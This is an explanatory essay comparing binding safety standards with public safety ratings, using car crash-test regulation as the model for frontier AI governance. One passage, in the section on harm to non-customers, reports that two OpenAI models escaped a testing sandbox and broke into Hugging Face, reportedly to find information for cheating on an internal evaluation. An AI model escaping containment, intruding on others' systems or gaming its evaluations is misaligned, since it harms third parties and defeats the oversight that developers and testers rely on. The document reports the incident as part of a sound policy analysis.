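# Mandatory minimum standards versus public safety ratings for AI models

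## How minimum standards and public ratings work

A minimum safety standard is a requirement that every product must meet before or while it is on sale, with a penalty for failure. A public safety rating is a published score from a standardised test that no maker has to pass. Cars have had both for decades. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the standards and also runs a rating scheme. People on each side of the argument about how to make advanced artificial intelligence safer now cite its record.

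Under a minimum standard, a maker whose product falls short must improve it or withdraw it, while a maker whose product already exceeds the standard gains nothing in law by going further. With a public rating, a maker can earn a better score to advertise by improving a product of any quality, but it can also go on selling a product with a bad score. Ratings influence makers only through the people who read and act on them, mostly buyers and sometimes insurers or journalists.

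### Performance standards and process standards

A performance standard sets a measured result and leaves the method to the maker. The American rule on fuel systems, for example, lets engineers decide how to protect the tank. According to Hollowell and Hackney's *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, a car that has just been through a barrier crash must lose no more than one ounce of fuel a minute in a static rollover test.

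A process standard sets what a company must do. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, meaning a plan for testing their models for severe risks and responding to what they find (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models). An inspector enforcing such a rule checks whether the company followed its own framework, since the rule sets no numerical threshold for the model itself.

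A company can fully comply with a process standard and still release something dangerous if its plan was poor. A performance standard closes that gap, but only where a reliable test and a defensible threshold already exist. American car law requires standards of this kind. The U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance", and its *§ 30111. Standards* requires each one to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". In practice, though, the car rules are not purely performance standards. Standard No. 208, on protecting occupants in a crash, sets injury limits but also requires particular equipment, including seat belts and frontal air bags.

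### The car institutions

Congress established minimum safety standards for vehicles in the United States with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of September 1966. Nearly all of the first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) applied to vehicles built from 1 January 1968 onward. The crash-related standards now include requirements for padded instrument panels, steering columns that yield under the driver's chest, door latches and roof strength.

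In the United States, a carmaker certifies that a car meets every standard and starts selling it without government approval, and NHTSA checks afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance, the agency has picked vehicles each year since 1968, bought them from ordinary dealerships so that it tests what a customer would get, and sent them to contract laboratories. If a vehicle appears to fail, the agency opens an investigation in which the maker can examine the car, the instruments and the data. If the evidence holds up, the agency tells the maker that a recall is warranted. If the maker refuses, the agency issues an initial decision of noncompliance and holds a public hearing, and then the head of the agency makes a final decision.

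NHTSA runs few compliance tests. It ran only 145 frontal tests between 1987 and 1992, according to *Highway Safety* (1995), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Manufacturers presumably comply less because they expect to be tested than because failing a test can lead to civil penalties, an expensive recall and lawsuits.

Europe requires approval before a vehicle is sold. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines type-approval as the procedure by which a national authority certifies that a type of vehicle satisfies the technical requirements. Testing laboratories designated by the authority carry out the tests. The maker then issues a certificate for each car it builds, stating that the car conforms to the approved type, and other officials monitor vehicles already on the market. *Comparative Overview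 EU-US Vehicle Standards*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, draws the same contrast between approval before marketing in Europe and self-certification by makers in America.

Type-approval and self-certification both enforce minimum standards, but they catch bad designs at different times. Type-approval should keep a bad design off the road, provided the test can detect the fault, while under self-certification the design may sell for months before a recall. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) argues that self-certification spares makers the cost and delay of government testing and lets them bring new safety technology to market sooner. The agency is defending its own system, but the tradeoff between speed and early detection is real, and it matters more for a product that changes every few weeks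 than for one that changes every few years.

The rating scheme came later. A 1972 law required the government to give consumers a measure of how well different cars protect their occupants, and in 1978 NHTSA ran the first crash tests of its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), the program's two goals are to help people compare cars and to create a market incentive for makers to build safer ones. It sets no minimum level of performance. It is also cheap for a government program. In fiscal year 2004 NHTSA spent $7.7 million on the program and ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests, and crash ratings were available for about 85 percent of the new vehicles that Americans bought.

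Other organizations copied the idea. Euro NCAP rates cars in Europe, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American auto insurers, has rated cars using its own crash tests since 1995. When GAO compared the schemes in 2005, it found that they shared the same two goals but used different crashes and scoring. For instance, inspectors at Euro NCAP and IIHS checked the wreck for intrusion into the passenger compartment and adjusted the score, while NHTSA relied on readings from the dummies. Euro NCAP also tested how a car treats a pedestrian it hits. IIHS has no legal power over carmakers, so a rating scheme can evidently work without a statute if it has the money to buy cars to crash and an audience for the results.

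### One crash at 30 mph and another at 35

For some years, NHTSA's compliance test and its rating test, NCAP, were almost the same crash, which makes the two instruments easy to compare. In both, a car with instrumented dummies in the front seats hit a fixed rigid barrier head-on, at 30 miles per hour in the compliance test and 35 in NCAP. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the NCAP crash involved 36 percent more energy. NHTSA wanted a crash severe enough to show differences between cars.

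In the compliance test, the law set a ceiling on each reading: 60 g of chest acceleration, 2,250 pounds of force along the thighbone, and a score of 1,000 on the head injury criterion (HIC). One of the two permitted dummy types could also measure how far the chest compressed, and there the limit was 3 inches. HIC combines how hard the head decelerates with how long the deceleration lasts:

HIC = (average head acceleration, in g)^2.5 × (duration, in seconds)

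The duration can be at most 36 milliseconds. A head that decelerates at a steady 60 g for that long scores about 1,004, just over the limit of 1,000. NHTSA chose that limit because it associated the score with a one-in-six chance of a serious skull injury. A car that exceeded any of the limits faced an investigation and usually a recall, and after a finding of noncompliance nobody could sell the model in the United States. A car that scored 999 got the same passing result as one that scored 300.

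NCAP took the same measurements and did something else with them. From December 1993 NHTSA converted the head and chest readings into a chance of serious injury, using formulas that GAO reproduces:

P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

P(combined) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

Five stars meant a combined chance of at most 10 percent, four stars at most 20, three at most 35, two at most 45, and one star more than 45.

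A hypothetical car that lands exactly on both legal limits, with a HIC of 1,000 and a chest reading of 60 g, has a head risk of 18 percent and a chest risk of 20 percent. These combine to 34 percent, which earns three stars. If engineers lowered the readings to 500 and 40 g, the combined risk would fall to 9 percent and the car would earn five stars. If the head reading instead rose to 1,100 and the chest reading stayed at 60 g, the risk would rise to 39 percent and the car would drop to two stars, but dealers could still sell it. In the compliance test, the first two sets of readings would receive the same pass, and the third would fail because its head reading is over the limit.

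The NCAP crash test also differed from the legally required one in its use of seat belts. In the compliance test of that period, technicians left manual belts unfastened and relied on air bags and automatic belts. The rationale was that a car able to protect people who don't buckle up will also protect those who do. In the NCAP test, technicians fastened all the belts. Although the rating was voluntary on paper, people in the industry told GAO that the NCAP test had become the de facto regulation.

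The belted crash test required by law was raised from 30 mph to 35 mph, the speed already used in the NCAP rating test. A rule that NHTSA issued in 2000 made the change for the average-male dummy, phased in from September 2007, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2006) did the same for a small-female dummy from September 2009. The agency noted that it and the industry already had long experience with crash tests at that speed from NCAP.

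### Frontier models and system cards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that qualifies today may no longer qualify next year. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model.

Before release, developers test such models for severe risks, mostly by assessing what a model could do if someone misused it or it acted without supervision. In December 2025, METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's framework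 rules out releasing a model above that threshold until safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access) have reduced the risk enough.

Testing against a threshold like that takes several kinds of evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Seven of the twelve frameworks also commit the developer to drawing out the model's full ability during tests. Testers who didn't try hard enough to do this would make the model look safer than it is, a problem with no real equivalent in car crash tests.

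The developer publishes a system card, which typically describes the tests, their results, the safeguards the developer added and its own conclusions about which thresholds the model has reached. A card is closer to the record of in-house crash tests behind a carmaker's self-certification than to a star rating, because the company that built the model chooses the tests and draws the conclusions. Another company may measure different things against different thresholds, so readers can't compare two cards as directly as car buyers compare star ratings. For example, Meta's framework covers cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Unlike a high star rating, a high score on a test of dangerous capability is a bad sign unless the safeguards work.

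### Five makers

Suppose five makers of cars or AI models sell products with safety scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. If a government required a score of at least 5, the two makers below that could improve just enough to comply. If someone published ratings instead, the lowest-scoring maker could ignore them while the other four each improved by one point.

| Maker | Before | With a floor of 5 | With a rating |
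|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The averages are identical, but the worst product scores 5 under the floor and 2 under the rating. Which outcome is better depends on whether harm is determined by the average product or the worst one. If all makers sell the same amount and every point of safety prevents the same amount of harm, the two policies reduce harm equally. If each extra point instead halves the harm a product does, the floor removes about 71 percent of the total and the rating only 15 percent, because maker A was causing most of it. Differences in sales can favor the rating. If the makers have market shares of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 percent, from worst to best, the average safety score of products sold rises by 0.25 points under the floor and 0.95 under the rating.

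Road deaths seem to add up across the whole fleet. Hollowell and Hackney count 39,235 deaths in 34,928 fatal crashes in 1992, just over one death per crash, so no single unsafe car model could account for most of the deaths unless a great many people drove it. Deliberate misuse of an AI model is different, because a person who wants help with a weapon can choose which model to ask and has good reason to pick the one rated 2.

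## The case for binding minimum standards

Supporters of binding standards think some protections shouldn't depend on what a maker chooses to offer or a buyer chooses to pay for. Catherine Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer, health and insurance groups, made that case for cars to a House subcommittee. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Chase (2020) asked Congress to make proven crash-prevention technology standard equipment on new vehicles and set a minimum level of performance for it. She objected that carmakers often sold such technology only in expensive option packages and that no rule ensured it worked.

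Consumer Reports, which is best known for rating products, took the same position. Its safety-policy manager, William Wallace, complained that carmakers "put the burden on people to research, understand, and often pay extra" for features that save lives, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Consumer Reports estimated that fitting existing safety technology to every vehicle in the country would save 16,800 to 20,500 lives a year, roughly half the number of road deaths in 2018. Systems already on sale would save about 11,800 of those lives, and drunk-driving prevention and radio links between cars would save the rest. A mandate on new vehicles would take many years to have its full effect because old cars stay on the road.

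Some of the companies that would have to obey binding rules are asking for them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's call for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Under such regulation, duties would grow with what a model can do. Lehane wants common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at AI companies had signed a letter asking for government help in building a mechanism to slow frontier AI if necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark.

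British parliamentarians have made similar demands. Holmes (2026), a member of the House of Lords, wrote in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that a voluntary, wait-and-see approach "can no longer be accepted". In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single regulator with the power to punish violations. It also wanted high-risk systems to need prior approval, which is closer to Europe's type-approval of cars than to American self-certification. However, the British data-protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

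### Makers who ignore their scores

The worst of the five makers in the earlier example ignored its rating, and a real company could have good reason to do the same. If a carmaker sells mainly to people who shop on price, a poor rating may cost it less in lost sales than fixing the car would. A binding minimum standard would stop the company from selling a car that fails to meet it.

Chase used headlights as an example. IIHS reported in late 2018 that headlights were improving but that those on base models still lit the road badly, so the buyers who spent least got the worst lights.

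An AI developer may be able to avoid being scored. IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking anyone, but an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has no statutory power and works with developers only on a voluntary basis.

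Critics answer that a minimum standard may become outdated as products change. Chase's own testimony supports them. She wanted an upgrade to the federal headlight standard, and she complained that the Department of Transportation still hadn't issued a rule on rear seat-belt reminders more than four years after Congress's October 2015 deadline. With delays that long, a numerical limit for models that change every few weeks could be useless before it took effect. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise similar concerns about the British proposal, noting that an act takes time to draft and implement and that AI companies keep updating their products after release.

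Lehane replies that a federal framework should evolve with the technology, and that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Congress could write a general duty into the statute and leave the tests to an agency. But NHTSA already has the power to rewrite its standards, and the belt rule even had a deadline, so the legal power to update standards evidently isn't enough to keep them current. A more modest but stronger reply is that an outdated minimum standard still keeps out anything that fails it, and a rating scheme can still assess whatever passes. This is less reassuring for AI than for cars, because new abilities bring new dangers that an old rule may not cover.

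### Harm to people who are not customers

Suppose a safety feature costs $100 per car and prevents, on average, $60 of harm to the owner and $90 of harm to other people. It prevents $150 of harm for $100, so it is worth having, but an owner who thinks only of himself won't pay more than $60 for it. A rule requiring the feature would solve this problem, but a perfectly accurate rating wouldn't, because he could understand the numbers and still decline.

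Chase raised the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car with self-driving features in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing the car, not selling it, so a safety rating could not have influenced any buyer's choice. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, also happened during testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Lehane now wants the law to require developers to promptly notify outsiders whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing.

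A rating can include harm to others, as Euro NCAP's pedestrian test does. Such a rating helps if buyers care about strangers, or if courts and insurers make owners pay for the harm they cause. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest disasters.

If buyers won't demand this protection, officials have to decide how much of it to require, and the people who know most about the product work for the companies that make it. Those companies may end up writing the standard or checking their own compliance. Chase's testimony gives an example from aviation, where aircraft need government certification. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had reportedly delegated many parts of the certification to Boeing, and it never fully evaluated the automated system that investigators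 came to suspect. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI has already given Congress a list of requirements it wants "imposed on itself and its competitors".

Lehane answers that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today, so public standards with independent verification would reduce their control. Chase drew a similar lesson from the Boeing crashes and wanted the regulator to do more of the evaluating itself. They are right that companies still have influence when they are left alone. But if the industry controls a standard, official approval may persuade customers and legislators that somebody independent has checked the product, and they may stop asking questions.

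### Spending on safety without losing ground

Safeguards take money and time. OpenAI said that improving the security of its training and evaluations had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A company that accepts such expenses and delays may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

A made-up example shows how this can trap two developers who would both be better off being careful. They share a market worth $100 million a year, and safeguards cost each of them $10 million. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one pays for safeguards, its slower releases cut its sales to $30 million, and the other sells $70 million. Each developer without safeguards also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, with an expected cost of $8 million to each company. One developer's annual profit, in millions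 of dollars, then looks like this:

| | Rival pays for safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for safeguards | 40 | 12 |
| Developer skips them | 62 | 34 |

The developer earns more by skipping the safeguards, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $34 million each, when they could have earned $40 million each by paying for them. A rule that makes both pay solves this problem, which is why a company might sincerely ask a government to regulate it. Without the accident costs, however, each company would earn $50 million by skipping safeguards, and neither would want the rule even if the public did.

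Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow development without regulation.

The same rule may also protect large companies from small ones. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and review committees would burden newer developers most and could create a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules in August 2025, when it wrote to California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often couldn't. OpenAI (2025) also warned that a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety". A year later, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to Senate Bill 53.

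Lehane wants federal safety rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and California's law already applies its framework requirement only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Kimura himself accepted that stricter rules could be necessary and also help OpenAI keep its lead.

Exempting small developers keeps the rules from protecting large ones against competition, but an exempt developer may be careless. The exemption works only while dangerous abilities remain expensive to build. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. Lawmakers would then have to either extend the rules to small developers, which would give large ones some protection from competition, or exempt some dangerous models. National standards also do not restrain foreign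 rivals, so supporters such as Lehane want compatible international standards as well.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

A company could promise to meet a minimum standard voluntarily. Chase distrusted such promises, partly because the twenty carmakers that agreed in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking could each abandon the agreement without penalty. Anthropic has since provided the main example of this problem in AI.

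Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The policy relied on capability thresholds. A model would cross one of these if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger safeguards.

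On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding set of measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one, in two circumstances. It will delay if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to catch up on safety if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise applies in a close race against companies that can't show this.

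Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. It said that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

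Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was concern for the world and how much was concern for the business. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen. Either way, it gave up the promise before the most expensive part took effect, as supporters of binding minimum standards would predict. Anthropic even agrees with much of their remedy. It wrote that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are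 adequate.

Voluntary restraint outlasted the pledge. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, in its log of changes to the policy, that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training. According to Fortune, some people in the industry credited the researchers' letter for the pauses. An AI commentator who posts as Roon welcomed them but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before a loss of control.

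Laws that rely on thresholds would run into the same trouble Anthropic did. If a developer with full access to its own model can't tell whether the model has passed a threshold, a government inspector will struggle to tell too. A law could put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's old policy did. It could also require a convincing safety argument instead of a fixed list of controls. Anthropic now prefers this approach because it found such lists too rigid. Judging arguments would leave more room for new kinds of models, but it would lose the main advantage of a crash-test limit, which is that anyone with the right equipment can check the result.

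Legislators can break promises too. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's proposals were close to a regulatory structure that the EU had just agreed to scale back. But a legislature has to weaken a law in public, and usually for every company at once. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust. The public may first see the new version on the day it takes effect.

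## The case for public safety ratings

The people who run car ratings mostly want binding standards too. In *#NCAP40*, David Ward called the combination of standards and ratings the "winning formula" for safer cars. Ward used to lead Global NCAP, which helps set up crash-rating programs around the world, and before that he campaigned for tougher European crash-test laws and for the launch of Euro NCAP. In his account, regulation pushes safer cars onto the market, and ratings create demand for them. He thinks ratings can do things that a law can't, or can't do soon enough.

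In December 2024, MLCommons, a non-profit consortium best known for its speed tests of AI systems, released AILuminate, which grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent" on how they respond to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. According to WIRED's article *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, MLCommons wanted it to work like car safety ratings, with developers competing for good scores and the standard improving over time. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that at the launch the consortium's president, Peter Mattson, compared AI with the car and aviation industries, where he said rigorous measurement had made products safer.

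### Improvement beyond the legal minimum

When one carmaker advertises a score well above the legal minimum, its rivals have a reason to catch up. Once nearly every car earns top marks, the rater can make the test harder and start the competition again. Ward's rule of thumb is to make the test harder when most tested models have five stars.

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) reports that when the agency started recommending cars with forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that could pass its test. By 2023, 92 percent did. It also reports that the share with automatic braking that could pass the agency's test rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent of 2023 models. The ratings probably don't explain all of the growth, because the twenty carmakers' voluntary agreement on automatic braking covered many of the same years.

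Truck trailers provide cleaner evidence. A trailer has a guard at the back to stop a car from sliding underneath. In *Testimony by David Harkey* (2025), the IIHS president told a House subcommittee that his organization began testing these guards and giving an award for strong ones because NHTSA was slow to update its rule. In 2015, 1 percent of trailers sold in the United States met the award's criteria, and ten years later more than two-thirds did. NHTSA updated its rule in 2022, but the new version is much less demanding than the award, so it can't explain most of the improvement.

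However, a rating no longer encourages improvement once every product has the top score. In a 2018 speech reported in RoadSafe's *Trust but Verify*, Ward said that 87 percent of new models in Europe had a Euro NCAP rating and that 79 percent of those had five stars. By his rule of thumb, the test had become too easy. Euro NCAP (2025) has now announced its largest revision since 2009 and plans to update its tests every three years.

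A single grade can also hide a serious weakness. If a rater averaged four scores, a car with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 35 would get the same 80 as a car that scored 80 on all four. Euro NCAP scores cars separately on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash, and a car must reach a minimum in each to earn a given number of stars. If that minimum were 60, the first car would lose stars, so the rule protects even buyers who look only at the stars.

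AILuminate gives models an overall grade for non-experts and separate grades for experts on twelve hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The separate grades help a company choose a model for, say, a mental-health service, but they do little for someone who reads only the overall grade. They also don't show whether a model scored well by being less useful. AILuminate checks whether each response breaks its rules, so a chatbot that refused every request would presumably do very well and be useless.

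### Changing the test without a new rule

A federal safety standard has to go through public comment and may then face a lawsuit, whereas a private rater can announce a new test and start using it. Ward thinks raters should include tests "that are not ready or even suitable for regulation", because a bad result does some harm to the maker's reputation but doesn't take the car off the market.

IIHS has used this freedom often. It made its side-crash test more severe in 2021 and added back-seat passengers to its oldest frontal test in 2022. When it toughened its test of collision warnings and automatic braking, only three of the first ten small SUVs passed. *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test*, published by Cars.com, reports that less than a year later, 22 of the 30 vehicles in the latest evaluation passed. The two groups contained different vehicles, so the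 comparison may exaggerate the improvement, but some carmakers clearly reacted within months.

Rebecca Weiss, the executive director of MLCommons, made the same argument for AI. She said that policymakers have good intentions but "sometimes aren't necessarily able to keep up with the industry".

The American government's own rating program does little to support this argument. NHTSA last gave it a major upgrade for 2011 models. In late 2024 the agency decided to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies for 2026 models, but in September 2025 it delayed the changes by a year. It agreed to give early credit for the driver-assistance technologies but not for pedestrian protection. A rating program run by a regulator can evidently be as slow to change as a regulation, so it is mainly independent raters that have the advantage in speed.

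### The carmakers' plan

NHTSA postponed the changes at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that represents General Motors, Volkswagen and most other large carmakers. The group said that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings on the original schedule, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). It also complained, more fairly, that NHTSA hadn't published its procedure for the pedestrian tests, so carmakers couldn't find out how their cars would do or what to change.

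NHTSA accepted the second complaint but rejected the first, replying that a program for rewarding cars that exceed the legal minimum doesn't need most vehicles to pass at the start. The Alliance also objected to NHTSA's plan to award checkmarks for the new features, arguing that checkmarks would give makers little reason to make small improvements. This is also the usual argument for ratings over minimum standards. NHTSA agreed that graded scores had benefits but pointed out that checkmarks had already worked for collision warnings.

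The auto industry had been asking for a better rating program for years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Auto Innovators Releases Plan to Advance Safety at the Speed of Innovation* (2021) noted that the program didn't rate technologies such as automatic braking. In *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA's NCAP should too* (4 December 2025), the group's president, John Bozzella, complained that the program still wasn't keeping pace with new technology and announced a second plan.

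That plan, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0*, asks NHTSA to review its schedule of future tests every three years. It would give the program its own staff, more independence from the agency's rulemaking office, and more money to tell the public about the ratings. Carmakers would test more of their own cars and report the results, with NHTSA auditing some of them. A committee of manufacturers, suppliers, safety advocates and academics would advise on changes. A House draft of the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2025), dated three days before the plan, would similarly create a separate office for the program.

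A regular schedule and a dedicated staff would probably make the program faster. Other parts of the plan would give carmakers more influence over their own grades, especially self-reporting and the request that new tests build on established industry standards. Under the plan, NHTSA would also align the ratings with its "deregulatory priorities", and according to the plan, a good voluntary program "can reduce or even eliminate the need for more restrictive regulatory requirements". Carmakers stand to gain if ratings replace legal requirements, because they are free to ignore ratings.

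Ward has a low opinion of trade groups like this one. He says they "always move at the speed of their least competitive member" and have been a "drag anchor" on ratings around the world. He does value talking to individual manufacturers, because a good or bad score gives more influence to the engineers and brand managers who want to do better.

### Rating products that no law covers

IIHS can act before Congress or NHTSA agrees that something is a problem. Harkey told the subcommittee that IIHS ratings alone were driving improvements in headlights, which Chase wanted the government to regulate. In *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, IIHS scientist Kidd (2024) wrote that NHTSA had issued no safety rules for systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, and that this had turned the institute into a "de facto regulator". IIHS now rates how well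 these systems keep drivers paying attention.

Ratings can also help get a law passed. When Global NCAP first tested Indian cars in 2014, nearly all of them received zero stars. Andy Palmer, then a vice-president of Nissan, said that people who criticized such cars for not meeting American or European standards were "living in a dream world", according to Autocar Professional's *Democratising safety*. India later set requirements for front and side crashes and for pedestrian protection, and in December 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first Indian car to earn five stars. Because the law and the ratings changed in the same few years, their effects on the cars are hard to separate.

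For AI, this argument appeals most to people who expect little from governments. *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI* said that independent tests might matter more because Donald Trump, then about to return to office, had promised to scrap Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

But IIHS doesn't claim its ratings are enough. Kidd conceded that "we can't compel them to make changes", and Harkey said that trucks with weak guards will stay on the road until NHTSA improves its rule. A rater without legal power also needs money and products to test, and the easiest source is often the industry it rates.

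IIHS avoids this problem unusually well. The insurers that fund it lose money when cars injure people, so they have good reason to want accurate scores. MLCommons is closer to the companies it grades. When it launched AILuminate, its roughly 125 member organizations included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Mattson was also a senior staff engineer at Google, and employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the paper that describes the benchmark.

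In the first results, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored "very good", and models from OpenAI and Meta scored "good". The only "poor" grade went to OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. Large companies spend heavily on training their models to refuse harmful requests, and Mattson said that OLMo's makers hadn't designed it with safety in mind, so the results don't prove bias. But a rater with no ties to the companies that scored well would find it easier to convince people that its grades were fair.

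MLCommons has some protections. Ghosh and colleagues say that its board balances academics, small companies and large ones, and that anyone could join the group that developed the benchmark. MLCommons also keeps its test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. But Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that hidden tests might reduce trust, since outsiders can't inspect the questions.

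Access to models is harder to fix. A rater can pay to use a released chatbot, but only the developer can provide a model that is unreleased or has its safeguards removed. Even the American government has relied on agreements with developers to get such models. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with few or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse access. A law could force it to cooperate, but the rating would then depend on legislation.

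### Tests that lawmakers can use later

Before a government can set a fair numerical limit, someone has to develop a test that gives consistent results and measure how existing products perform on it. Raters do this work routinely, as NHTSA did with its 35 mph crash test before the law required testing at that speed.

IIHS offers two more examples. It rated roof strength from 2009 to 2022 and dropped the test after the federal government adopted similar standards, according to IIHS (2026). The same source credits IIHS crash tests as a whole with saving 48,352 lives. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety Issues Public Comment to DOT* records that IIHS supported NHTSA's proposed rule on automatic braking, saying it would "codify and extend" the performance that IIHS ratings were already checking. IIHS then wanted NHTSA's ratings to cover harder cases, such as crashes with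 motorcycles and bicycles. Used this way, ratings test what is possible, and testers can move to harder tests once the law requires what has become normal.

MLCommons hopes its benchmark will play a similar role. Ghosh and colleagues list the "creation of standards and policies" among the benchmark's three main objectives, and Vidgen and colleagues name regulators as one audience for the earlier version.

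The danger is that mandatory standards never follow. A popular rating gives opponents of regulation a reason to say that the problem is already being solved, as the carmakers come close to doing in their plan. The public may believe them if it thinks a good score certifies that a model is safe.

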